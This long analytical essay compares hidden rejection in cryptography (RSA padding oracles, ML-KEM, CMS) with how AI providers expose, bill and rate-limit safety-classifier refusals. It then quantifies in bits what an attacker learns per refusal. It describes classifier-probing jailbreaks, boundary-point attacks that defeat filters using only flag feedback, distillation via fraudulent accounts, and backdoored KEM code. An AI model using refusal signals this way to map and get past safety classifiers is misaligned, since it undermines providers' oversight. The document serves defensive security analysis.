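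In GnuTLS, the likely cause was a call to a logging function used only for debugging. Kario removed the logging lines and found no remaining timing difference after 34 million connections for each type of test message. OpenSSL's leak came from its arithmetic, which dropped leading zeros to save memory and time, as many libraries for large numbers do. A decrypted number that started with zeros was therefore processed faster, by less than 30 nanoseconds.

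Many developers had assumed that leaks of a few hundred nanoseconds were too small to exploit. Kario blames the usual statistical tests, which assume that successive measurements are independent, though they rarely are on a real computer. He compared measurements in pairs taken close together, so that slow changes in the machine or network affected both. Red Hat's web page on the research, *The Marvin Attack*, reports that this method detected differences of a few processor cycles across a production network several kilometres long. An attacker can make up for a smaller leak by collecting more observations.

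The page lists 37 affected projects, among them Java, Go, Node.js, Ruby, Apple's corecrypto and the Linux kernel. When Red Hat published its results, only two of the tested implementations of RSA decryption, BearSSL and BoringSSL, had passed. A third library, rustls, was safe because it didn't support RSA encryption in TLS.

### A random message instead of an error

The maintainers of the two Python libraries tried to repair them, but Red Hat found both attempts ineffective. While OpenSSL returned an error for bad padding, every program that called it had to handle that error without any visible difference in behaviour. In *rsa*, the log entry for his change to OpenSSL's code, Kario (2022) judged it unlikely that most users did this correctly. With his change, OpenSSL returns a random-looking message instead of an error, as NSS had already begun to do at his suggestion.

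The substitute has to satisfy several conditions:

- Like ML-KEM's rejection key, it must be the same each time for a given ciphertext and private key, so the library computes it by hashing the two together.
- Its length must vary too. Real messages come in many lengths, so a substitute of fixed length would be recognisable. The library derives a plausible length from the same secret material.
- Different libraries must produce identical substitutes. If a company used one private key with both OpenSSL and NSS, and they returned different messages for the same ciphertext, an attacker would know that the padding was bad.

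The third condition also applies to successive versions of one library, so the OpenSSL code always uses the same hash function. Kario (2024) set out the method in a draft internet specification, *Implementation Guidance for the PKCS #1 RSA Cryptography Specification*.

An attacker might try to detect a substitute message by encrypting it and checking whether the result matches the original ciphertext. The random padding prevents this, because even the shortest allowed padding gives almost 2^64 possible ciphertexts for one message.

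The change appeared in OpenSSL 3.2.0, and *Implicit rejection of PKCS#1 v1.5 RSA*, an Ubuntu bug report by Fernandez Gonzalez (2024), lists versions of the patch for two older releases. In NSS, the same kind of substitution alone reduced the timing difference from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds but left a timing difference that appeared to come from the arithmetic library. Kario calls the method a last resort and would rather see developers drop the old padding, as the designers of TLS 1.3 did in 2018 when they removed RSA key exchange.

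### Software that relied on the error

Some programs had a legitimate use for the error. Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS) is a format for encrypted messages, including S/MIME email. A CMS message to several people contains a separately encrypted copy of its content key for each recipient. A program that doesn't know which copy is its user's can try the user's private key on each one. An error suggests that the copy was meant for someone else.

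With implicit rejection, every copy decrypts to something. The CMS code in OpenSSL treated any successful decryption as proof that it had found the right copy, so the new protection would have broken it. A comment in the patch distributed by openSUSE, a Linux distribution, notes that the code "incorrectly assumes" this and that the assumption was never true. A wrong key occasionally produces valid padding by chance, and implicit rejection would have made this rare mistake routine. In December 2022, in the same series of changes that added the protection, Kario switched it off for CMS and the related PKCS #7 format.

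That exception turned out to be a vulnerability. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42768* (2026), an entry in a Spanish security listing, dates it to 9 June 2026. According to the American entry for the same flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-42768*, an attacker who could send CMS messages to a program and observe its error codes or output might learn whether the padding was valid. The attacker could then decrypt other messages or forge signatures. OpenSSL rated the severity low because it knew of no application that exposed this flaw to a remote attacker and thought it very unlikely that one existed.

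OpenSSL has now turned implicit rejection on for CMS as well. If a program does not supply the recipient's certificate, OpenSSL tries the encrypted copies of the message key and uses the last one that yields a key of plausible form, so the user may get garbage instead of the message. Supplying the certificate prevents this because it identifies the right copy.

### Return codes in ML-KEM

A KEM's implicit rejection can become visible in similar ways. The software may take longer to reject a ciphertext than to accept one, or leave the result of the comparison in a flag that another program can read. Even if it does neither, the two sides hold different keys, so the first encrypted message fails its authentication check and the connection usually drops.

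In October 2023 the chipmaker NXP asked NIST whether ML-KEM software could return a success-or-failure code alongside the key. Renes (2023) made the company's case in *ML-KEM Decaps return code handling*, a post to NIST's mailing list. He argued that a program in a safety-critical system benefits from stopping as early as possible, and that chips need return codes anyway to report faulty hardware. Peter Schwabe, one of Kyber's designers, replied that the code is useful only to a program that acts on it, and that such a program has explicit rejection.

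Renes then questioned whether a rejection could stay hidden in any real system. He wrote that virtually every protocol eventually reacts to a rejected ciphertext, whether through a failed key check, a timeout or a message encrypted with the wrong key. Uri Blumenthal, another participant, agreed and could think of no counterexample. The only difference he saw was how long the signal took to arrive.

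David Cooper, speaking only for himself, disagreed and used RSA to explain why. A sender who followed the normal procedure knows what the shared key should be, so they can infer from a failed connection that the receiver rejected the ciphertext. Bleichenbacher's attacker, however, has altered a ciphertext without knowing the message inside, so they don't know the right key. They can't verify the receiver's reply whether it was authenticated with the real key or a substitute. The connection fails either way, so the attacker can't tell whether the ciphertext was rejected.

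Cooper's point limits what Renes can conclude from a dropped connection, because the drop reveals a rejection only if the attacker would have seen something else after an acceptance. The servers in the ROBOT study leaked information because their replies, which should have been the same until the final check, differed before it.

Renes answered that Kyber doesn't have RSA's problem, because its re-encryption check lets the sender predict whether a ciphertext will be accepted. Hamburg agreed that Kyber differs from RSA here, but thought it was too late to remove implicit rejection. Kathrin Hövelmanns cautioned that the proofs available then didn't rule out explicit rejection being weaker in practice. She and Kudinov narrowed that gap in 2025. NIST's final standard settled the practical question against NXP by forbidding software to return the result of the comparison.

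Error codes can also cause harm when programmers misread them. OpenSSL (2026) disclosed such a case in an RSA key encapsulation function. The underlying encryption routine returned the number of bytes written on success and −1 on failure, but the calling code checked only that the result was not zero. The calling code therefore treated failure as success and could send the other party leftover contents of the program's memory.

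### When the software itself is malicious

All these leaks were accidents. *Kleptographic Attacks against Implicit Rejection* (Joux, Loss and Wagner, 2024) considers an attacker, such as a dishonest vendor or an intelligence agency, who deliberately tampers with a KEM's code. The attacker can change only the parts that handle rejection. Ordinary key exchanges would still work, and a user who can run the software but not inspect it should not be able to detect the change.

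Their first attack alters decapsulation so that it derives the substitute key from the victim's private key, using encryption whose output looks random. The attacker submits invalid ciphertexts, collects the substitute keys and recovers the private key from them. For Kyber, Joux and colleagues calculated a success probability of 0.997 with negligible computation. Someone who found and analysed the altered code still could not use it against other victims, because only the attacker has the secret needed to read the keys.

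The other two attacks tamper with the creation of the secret seed rather than with decapsulation, and they require far more computation. One takes about 2^130 steps and the other about 2^106 after an enormous amount of preparation. Neither is practical today, but each roughly halves the intended 256-bit security level.

The model makes strong assumptions, since the attacker must get malicious code onto the victim's machine and then see the keys that decapsulation returns. But it reveals a drawback of implicit rejection that the usual proofs leave out. A substitute key contains 32 bytes that are supposed to look random, and an outsider has no easy way to check where they came from, so they can hide data that a fixed failure symbol has no room for.

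### The rest of the system

In most of the RSA cases, an exception, a logging call, an arithmetic routine or the handling of a network connection leaked the result of the padding check. Different people often wrote those parts, and some did not know there was anything to hide. Anyone who wants to disguise a refusal has to control everything the system does after the decision, including its timing and status codes, which AI services also expose.

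Implicit rejection may hide information that legitimate software needs. According to a comment in *ML-KEM*, a JavaScript implementation of the standard, decapsulation never throws an error, even if the sender used a different public key. A programmer who loads the wrong private key still gets a shared key and discovers the mistake only when decryption fails later. TLS can tolerate this because both sides soon check that their keys agree. CMS had no comparable check when a program tried its key on every copy, so without the error, users needed a certificate to identify the right copy.

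## What AI services tell a refused user, and what they charge

Programs that call an AI model need to detect when a request has failed, much as the CMS software did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document signals for a blocked request, often including the reason. Providers use charges, traffic limits, stored records and account suspensions to make it costly or risky for one customer to collect these signals in bulk.

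### The fields of a refusal

When a safety classifier blocks a request to one of Anthropic's newer Claude models, the developer's program receives an ordinary response with status code 200, which means success on the web. Anthropic warns that a developer who monitors only error rates will never see it. The refusal appears in the fields inside the response:

- The stop reason is "refusal". Programs should check this field because the more detailed ones can be empty.
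- The category is the policy area that triggered the classifier. It is null when the refusal doesn't fit a named area, and Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value.
- The explanation is a sentence for people to read. Its wording can change, so programs shouldn't depend on it.
- The usage record counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's sample refusal has 412 tokens of input and none of output.

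At the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, there were three named categories, according to Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic now lists five, and charges for some of these refusals:

| Category | Requests it covers | Charge if the refusal comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Could enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
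| bio | Could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Could help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Fall under another part of the usage policy | No |

Two of these categories have little to do with dangerous knowledge. The frontier_llm category enforces Anthropic's commercial terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the company made this restriction visible only after a backlash against its covert version. Developers can trigger the other category, reasoning_extraction, by accident, for example by asking for a "reasoning" field in structured output. Anthropic lists several wordings that can trigger it and explains how to get a summary of the model's reasoning instead.

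All these fields go to the developer's program. Someone using an app built on Claude sees only what the developer chooses to show, which may be a message in the developer's own words. An attacker can see all the fields by opening a developer account.

### Before the answer, or halfway through it

If the classifier acts before the model produces any output, the answer field is empty. If it acts later, the user may already have read part of the answer, and Anthropic tells developers to treat that part as incomplete and discard it. In either case, Anthropic also tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

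Developers can avoid most of this by turning on fallback for each request. Anthropic's system then runs a declined request on another Claude model within the same call. By default, it chooses the model based on the refusal category. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in September, Claude Opus 4.8 took over cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 took over biology tasks. The reasoning_extraction category has no recommended fallback, so that refusal stands. Developers can also name up to three fallback models.

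The handoff marker in a fallback response records which model declined, which one continued, and the category of the refusal. The user therefore learns as much about the policy area from a fallback as from an outright refusal.

If the developer receives the answer as a stream, piece by piece, the second model continues from the text the first one had already written. If the developer asked for the whole answer at once, the system drops the partial text and the second model starts from the beginning. When the block comes before any output, a streamed answer takes longer to start because the wait includes the declined attempt.

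Later turns in the same conversation usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which saves the cost of another attempt that would probably fail. These turns have no handoff marker because no model declined them, but the usage record still shows that a fallback model answered. Bricken and colleagues reported in June that streamed answers also had no marker if the classifier blocked the request before any output, so a developer had to check the usage record. According to the current documentation, the marker appears at the start of the answer.

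### How often sessions fall back

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This early figure includes both correct blocks and false positives. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests that the classifiers flagged may differ.

Some of the false positives were plainly harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although the same question later got a normal answer. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries at first so that it could release the model sooner. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the general approach of deliberately setting classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer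 harmful ones get through. The cybersecurity margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The company has since narrowed the filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this second reduction came from a policy change that let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. The launch figure combined all categories, so these reductions do not give a new overall rate.

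### What OpenAI and Google return

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, "cyber_policy", that shows the policy area behind a block but can have two causes. For most business customers, OpenAI monitors traffic for suspicious activity and may temporarily withdraw access to a model if the activity passes a threshold, after which requests fail with this code. For customers with zero data retention, whose traffic OpenAI does not keep, it also blocks individual requests and returns the same code. These customers cannot tell from the code alone whether OpenAI blocked one request or suspended their access.

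Other OpenAI messages disclose less. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a 2025 thread on the company's developer forum, a user posted an "invalid_prompt" error whose message mentioned the usage policy but no particular part of it. Messages have also become vaguer. According to OpenAI, some models and app versions still show an older notice about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", or the equivalent for biology. The newer notices say that the request needs additional safety checks, or that "This content can't be shown". According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, April 2026), OpenAI's programming tool Codex sent flagged requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and showed the user a notice about the change.

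Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes two layers of filters for its Gemini models. Built-in protections against severe harms are always active, and developers can configure further filters for content such as hate speech. The configurable filters are off by default, according to Google's *Safety settings*. They return far more detail than any refusal from Anthropic. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Generate text with safety settings* prints the category, whether the filter blocked the content, a probability, a numerical probability score and a severity. This is nearly everything the HaloGuard classifier calculates for its operator.

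But the developer sets the thresholds for these filters and can leave them off, so the scores are little evidence of any limit that Google imposes on the developer. According to Google Cloud, the prohibited-content code for blocked prompts belongs to a built-in filter and usually means child sexual abuse material. A blocked prompt can also return the code "OTHER" or a code for an unspecified reason.

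| Provider | Discloses the block? | Discloses the policy area? | Discloses a severity level? | Discloses which layer refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, as a stop reason | Usually, through one of five categories | No | Yes. Classifier blocks have their own marker, and model refusals arrive as text |
| OpenAI | Yes, as an error or a notice | Sometimes. "cyber_policy" does, but "invalid_prompt" and the newer notices don't | No, though developers can request separate moderation scores | Partly. "cyber_policy" can refer to one request or to suspended access |
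| Google | Yes, as a block reason or finish reason | Yes for configurable filters, only roughly for other blocks | Yes for configurable filters | Partly. The prohibited content code belongs to a built-in filter, but "OTHER" could mean several things |

The moderation scores in the OpenAI row come from a free tool for checking content. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says developers can request the scores along with an answer. The scores are meant to help developers filter their own applications, and they don't explain a "cyber_policy" error.

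Anyone trying to correct a mistaken refusal needs to know which layer refused. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, a GPT-5.4 model that had been working normally began to answer "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", even when the user typed only "hi". Xinyu He (2026), a Microsoft employee, asked on the company's support forum whether a content filter was responsible and, if so, how to turn it off. The refusal looked like something the model could have written itself, so a user could not tell from it whether to change the filter, the instructions or the model.

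### Why providers disclose so much

Developers have to handle a refusal differently from a network failure. Resending a request makes sense after a network failure, but after a refusal, the same model will usually refuse the request again. A program that mistook a refusal for a network failure could therefore keep retrying without result. The problem grows when a program runs several AI agents at once, because each agent makes its own requests. Bricken and colleagues explain that when a classifier blocks one agent, only that agent moves to the fallback model.

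The category helps a developer decide how to retry the request. Another Claude model can normally answer a question that a biology classifier has blocked, but a reasoning_extraction refusal calls for a different prompt. The category may also show a professional which exemption to apply for, since Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These give approved users models with looser filters. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes a similar scheme for security work.

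Providers also use complaints to find false positives. A statement from Anthropic, reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, lists three ways to report a mistaken flag: a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps and an appeal form for developers. The company says these reports help it tune the classifiers. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI asks people whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to send the exact safety message, the model, the time and the request number. A user who didn't know about a refusal would have no reason to report it.

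Even a visible refusal can give the user too little information to act on. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer of ordinary business software described appealing a warning for cyber abuse. The reply did not identify the prompt, the policy or anything to avoid in future. The developer worried about routine features, such as login systems and backups, that might have caused the warning. This is one person's account, but an honest user in that position has to guess what is allowed, and the easiest way to check a guess is to send another request.

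### Charging for refusals

AI providers can treat probing as login pages treat password guessing, by disclosing each refusal but making it harder to collect thousands of them. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it set a similar goal for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent all of them, so it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale.

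At the launch, Anthropic charged nothing for a refusal that came before any output. By September 2026 it had begun to charge for such refusals in three categories, bio, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction, with the stated purpose "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It charges for these early refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives, and says the list may change as it keeps measuring. If a refusal comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges the normal price for the input and the partial output in every category.

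The customer pays the model's usual rate for the text of the refused request. For Fable 5.1 that is $10 per million input tokens, so a refused 1,000-token request costs one cent. If each of the 198,000 red-teaming attempts against Anthropic's classifiers had been a 1,000-token request that ended in a charged refusal, the total would have been about $2,000. A company or a government could easily afford that, but it might deter someone who was only curious.

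Longer attempts cost more, because a developer sends the earlier conversation again with each new turn. A refusal after 100,000 tokens would cost a dollar at the full rate. But reusing text that the service has recently processed and stored costs only $0.25 per million tokens for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a lower input price for the newest model, $8 per million tokens.

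The condition about false positives protects honest customers, who would otherwise pay for the classifier's mistakes. It also makes cybersecurity refusals free if they come before any output, even though Anthropic expects attackers to be especially motivated to probe in this area because they can make money from it. The billing rules contain no figures on how many attempts the charge has prevented. Someone who uses fallback may pay twice, once for the refusal and once for the second model's answer, although Anthropic refunds the extra cost of storing the conversation again for most models.

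If Anthropic hid the category of a refusal but kept its current prices, a developer could still tell from the bill whether a refusal before any output belonged to one of the three charged categories. To make these refusals indistinguishable, Anthropic would also have to charge the same price for all of them.

### Traffic limits, stored records and bans

Providers limit how many requests and tokens a customer can send in a given period. Anthropic counts a refused request towards the limit for the model that refused it, even when the refusal is free. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists fair use and the prevention of abuse among the reasons for its limits, which apply to a whole organisation rather than to each user. Such limits slow down a probing campaign from one account, but they don't distinguish it from a busy legitimate application, and each additional account has its own allowance.

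A provider needs to compare requests over time to recognise a campaign. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It said the records would help it find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train models on it.

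After customers objected to the retention, Anthropic announced in September that businesses will be able to keep the records on cloud systems they control, and that by default their own staff will do any human review. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. The company says the new system will remain as good as any at preventing misuse, but in the meantime it has no stored traffic from these customers to search for patterns.

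Under OpenAI's rules, if it keeps a customer's traffic, it can wait for suspicious activity to build up before it suspends access. If it keeps nothing, it adds blocks on individual requests, which give an attacker an immediate verdict on each one. An attacker learns less about any single request from a suspension that follows many of them. Keeping no traffic protects the customer's privacy, but it can also give attackers a more informative decision oracle.

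OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company responds to repeated violations by users of GPT-5, particularly in biology and chemistry. Classifiers sort requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model. For an individual user, OpenAI may first delay the answer while it runs more checks, and no text appears if the checks fail. In a clear case, every later request from the user returns an "identifier blocked" error, which OpenAI says it currently can't reverse for an individual.

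OpenAI can block a single user of an application only if the developer sends a stable, anonymous identifier for each user. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. Without them, the whole organisation may lose access because of one user's probing. This gives developers a strong reason to watch their users, and many innocent people could lose a service.

A determined attacker can open more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns that used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to evade detection while collecting Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request records and information from other companies. It attributed one, which involved more than 150,000 exchanges, to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Account controls can therefore allow as many queries as a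 large red-teaming exercise uses, although these attackers were not mapping a safety filter.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) provides some evidence about the combined effect of the controls on its strongest models. It covers misuse by criminals, spyware vendors and suspected state groups. According to the broadcaster WDBO, only one of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, an attempt to copy its capabilities. But those models had been on general release for only a few months, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected. The models also had stricter classifiers than the older ones, so the low count can't show whether charges, traffic limits or bans deterred anyone.

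## How much an attacker learns from a refusal

Hiding the reason for a refusal withholds information from an attacker, but the refusal itself still reveals some. Information theory measures both amounts in bits, so they can be compared. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one.

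### The decision and the reason

A reply that the sender could have predicted carries little information. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare outcome carries more than a common one. The average over all outcomes is the entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined as

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Suppose a service refuses a tenth of the requests that someone sends, and each time names one of five equally likely reasons. Learning that a request was answered gives the sender 0.15 bits, because the sender expected an answer. Learning that a request was refused gives 3.32 bits. The average, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is 0.47 bits. This average is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, written h(p), so h(0.1) = 0.47.

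A reason carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, but only one reply in ten contains one, so reasons add 0.23 bits per reply on average. Shannon's rule for choices made in two steps is that the total entropy is the weighted sum of the entropies of the steps, so a reply carries about 0.47 + 0.23 = 0.70 bits. A uniform refusal removes the 0.23 bits for the reason and leaves the 0.47 bits for the decision.

If the service instead refuses nine tenths of the requests, the decision still carries 0.47 bits, because answers are now the rare outcome. But nine in ten replies now contain a reason, so the reason's contribution rises to 2.09 bits.

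| Share of requests refused | Bits from the decision | Bits from the reason | Share removed by a uniform refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 16% |
| One tenth | 0.47 | 0.23 | 33% |
| Half | 1.00 | 1.16 | 54% |
| Nine tenths | 0.47 | 2.09 | 82% |

The top row uses the refusal rate that Anthropic measured on harmless queries. Someone who sends ordinary requests learns almost nothing about the filter from a typical reply. The lower rows describe someone who keeps sending requests that the filter is likely to refuse, and there the reason makes up most of the information. By this measure, hiding reasons withholds more information from an attacker than from an ordinary user. But an ordinary user who is refused still loses the full 2.32 bits when they need them.

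The same calculation applies to billing. If Anthropic hid its five categories but kept its current prices, an attacker could still learn 0.97 of the 2.32 bits from the bill, assuming all five categories were equally likely.

### What the sender already knows

Entropy measures how unpredictable a reply is, whatever it may be about. A random 128-bit serial number on each refusal would add 128 bits of entropy without telling anyone anything about the filter. To exclude such padding, we need mutual information, the amount by which a reply Z reduces the uncertainty about some target T:

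I(Z; T) = H(T) − H(T | Z).

H(T) is the uncertainty before the reply, and H(T | Z) is what remains afterwards. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the reply, so an attacker in the example can learn at most 0.70 bits about the filter from one reply.

The probabilities in these formulas are the sender's own expectations, so a sender who can already predict the reply learns nothing from it. An explicit rejection is therefore nearly harmless in ML-KEM, where the sender usually knows in advance whether the ciphertext will be rejected.

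The reason for an AI refusal is often predictable too. Someone who asks for malware and is refused learns little from the label "cyber". If they were already 95% sure of that label and thought the other four equally unlikely, the reason would carry 0.39 bits per refusal instead of 2.32. Even if the service refused nine tenths of their requests, the reason would add only 0.35 bits per request on average, so the decision, at 0.47 bits, would again be the larger part. Assuming five equally likely reasons therefore overstates how effective hiding them would be against a person who knows what they asked for.

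An attacker learns more from the label when it is unexpected, for example when a biology question triggers a cybersecurity classifier. The label can also show which layer of the service refused. The layer may be hard to hide, because Hackett and Garraghan (2026) found in *Behind the Refusal* that an outsider can reliably tell a classifier block from a model refusal.

### Bits and usefulness

Shannon's theory leaves out what a message is worth to the person who receives it. The mathematician Warren Weaver explains this in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, taken from his introduction to Shannon's work. He warns against confusing information with meaning, because a message full of meaning and one of pure nonsense can carry equal amounts of information.

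Mutual information fixes part of the problem by counting only bits about a chosen target, but it weights those bits equally. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, considers it an unsatisfactory basis for security guarantees. Suppose two faulty programs each handle a random 64-bit key. One reveals the same 8 bits of the key on every run. The other reveals the whole key on one run in eight and nothing on the rest. Both leak 8 bits on average, but after a single run an attacker has one chance in 2^56 of guessing the first program's key and at least one chance in eight of guessing the second's. Smith describes an alternative theory that measures leakage by how vulnerable the secret is to a guess.

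Similarly, 0.47 bits about a filter's decision and 0.47 bits about its reason may not be equally useful to an attacker. The decision shows whether an attempt worked. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that knowing only whether a deployed classifier flagged each request can be enough to defeat it. However, the attempts set off many flags, which a provider could notice by monitoring requests in batches.

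How easily an attacker can read the signal also matters. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) argues that a visible flag gives anyone refining an attack clear feedback after each attempt, while an answer that is only slightly worse than usual is much harder to grade. Such an answer may contain thousands of bits, but the attacker has to do some work to extract the one that shows whether the safeguard was triggered.

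### Measuring leakage in language models

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tried to use mutual information to predict how many queries an attack needs. They defined the leakage per query as I(Z; T), where Z is everything the attacker sees in one reply and T is what the attacker wants to learn, such as whether an attack succeeds. They expected the number of queries N to be proportional to 1/I, so that more leakage would mean fewer queries.

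They studied three kinds of attack: attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions, attempts to obtain harmful answers, and attempts to recover text that researchers had made a model forget. The seven models were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Llama 4. For each attack, they varied what the attacker could see:

- the answer alone
- the answer with its logits, the numerical scores behind the model's choice of each token
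- the answer with the model's written reasoning
- the answer with both

With the answer alone, the attacks needed about a thousand queries. Adding logits cut this to about a hundred, and adding the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin write that the number of queries needed to get harmful answers fell by a factor of 10 to 100 with about half a bit of extra leakage per query.

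I(Z; T) cannot be measured directly from a model's output, so Kaneko and Baldwin trained a smaller language model to estimate it in three ways. Each was designed to give a figure no higher than the true one, and they used the largest of the three. They plotted N against I on logarithmic scales, separately for adaptive attacks and for non-adaptive ones, which ignore earlier replies. A slope of −1 on these plots means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries.

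| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Slope, non-adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

The adaptive slopes are very close to −1. The paper's text says that none differs significantly from −1, but its table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. With seven models and several tasks, one such value could easily arise by chance, and DeepSeek-R1's slope of −1.03 is still close to −1.

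For non-adaptive attacks, the slopes range from −0.32 to 0.26. An attack that ignores the replies gains nothing from extra disclosure, so I rises while N stays about the same. Kaneko and Baldwin stopped every attack after 2,000 queries, which may have flattened these slopes further if many of the slower attacks reached that limit.

The experiment supports the general idea that attackers who use feedback benefit from more of it. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because the attacker saw the model's answer, including any refusal, in all four settings. No setting compared a refusal that gives a reason with one that doesn't, or a visible refusal with a disguised one. Logits and written reasoning also give an attacker much more information than a category label does, so the fall from a thousand queries to a few dozen doesn't show how much a provider would gain by deleting the word "cyber"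 from a refusal.

### A lower bound that is too high

Alongside the experiments, Kaneko and Baldwin state a theorem. To bring the chance of error down to ε, they write, every attacker needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the most that any one query can leak. A simple case contradicts this. Let the target be a single yes-or-no fact with even odds, and let the reply state that fact outright. The reply then carries one bit, and one query gives the attacker certainty. For an error of 1%, however, the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries.

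The last step of the proof is invalid. The earlier steps use Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects the chance of a wrong guess to the information available. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* that a small chance of error requires the information revealed to come close to the initial uncertainty. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly put an upper limit of log₂(1/ε) on the attacker's remaining uncertainty, but they then treat the same quantity as a lower limit on the information the attacker has received.

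We can finish the argument differently. The attacker begins with one bit of uncertainty about the yes-or-no fact. Someone who guesses wrongly with probability ε has at most h(ε) bits left. The replies must have supplied the difference, and N replies supply at most N × I bits, so

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I.

For ε = 0.01, h(ε) is 0.08 and the minimum number of queries is 0.92/I. When the reply states the answer outright, I is 1 bit, so the minimum rounds up to one query.

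| Leakage per query | Minimum in the stated theorem | Minimum from Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 6.6 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 bits | 66 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 bits | 664 | 92 |

The stated minimum also fails when leakage is low. Suppose the reply reveals the answer one time in ten and is otherwise blank, so it leaks 0.1 bits per query. After 38 queries, an attacker has less than a 2% chance of having seen only blanks, and a blind guess would then be right half the time. The attacker's error rate is therefore below 1%, but the theorem's minimum is 66 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin kept the bound and its proof in the version they presented at NeurIPS.

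With or without the correction, the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the leakage I, so halving the leakage doubles the minimum. Both formulas therefore predict a slope of −1, and we can't tell from the measured slopes which one is right.

When replies are noisy, the number an attacker needs can still include a factor of log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) gives a rule for telling two random sources apart. Once ε is fairly small, the number of observations needed grows with log(1/ε) divided by the Hellinger divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The logarithm appears because the observer needs repeated observations to overcome the noise, and it disappears when a single reply is enough to distinguish the sources.

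A second gap between the theorem and the experiments is that the theorem concerns an attacker who wants to learn a fixed fact, while the experiments counted queries until an attack succeeded. If a lock has a thousand possible codes, each try shows whether that code works, but finding the right one still takes about 500 tries on average. Similarly, an attacker who sees immediately that each attempt has failed may still need many more attempts to find one that succeeds.

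A filter's boundary is more like the lock than like a single yes-or-no fact, because there are many places where it could lie. If the target has K equally likely possibilities, a common form of Fano's inequality, which Kaneko and Baldwin also derive, gives

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

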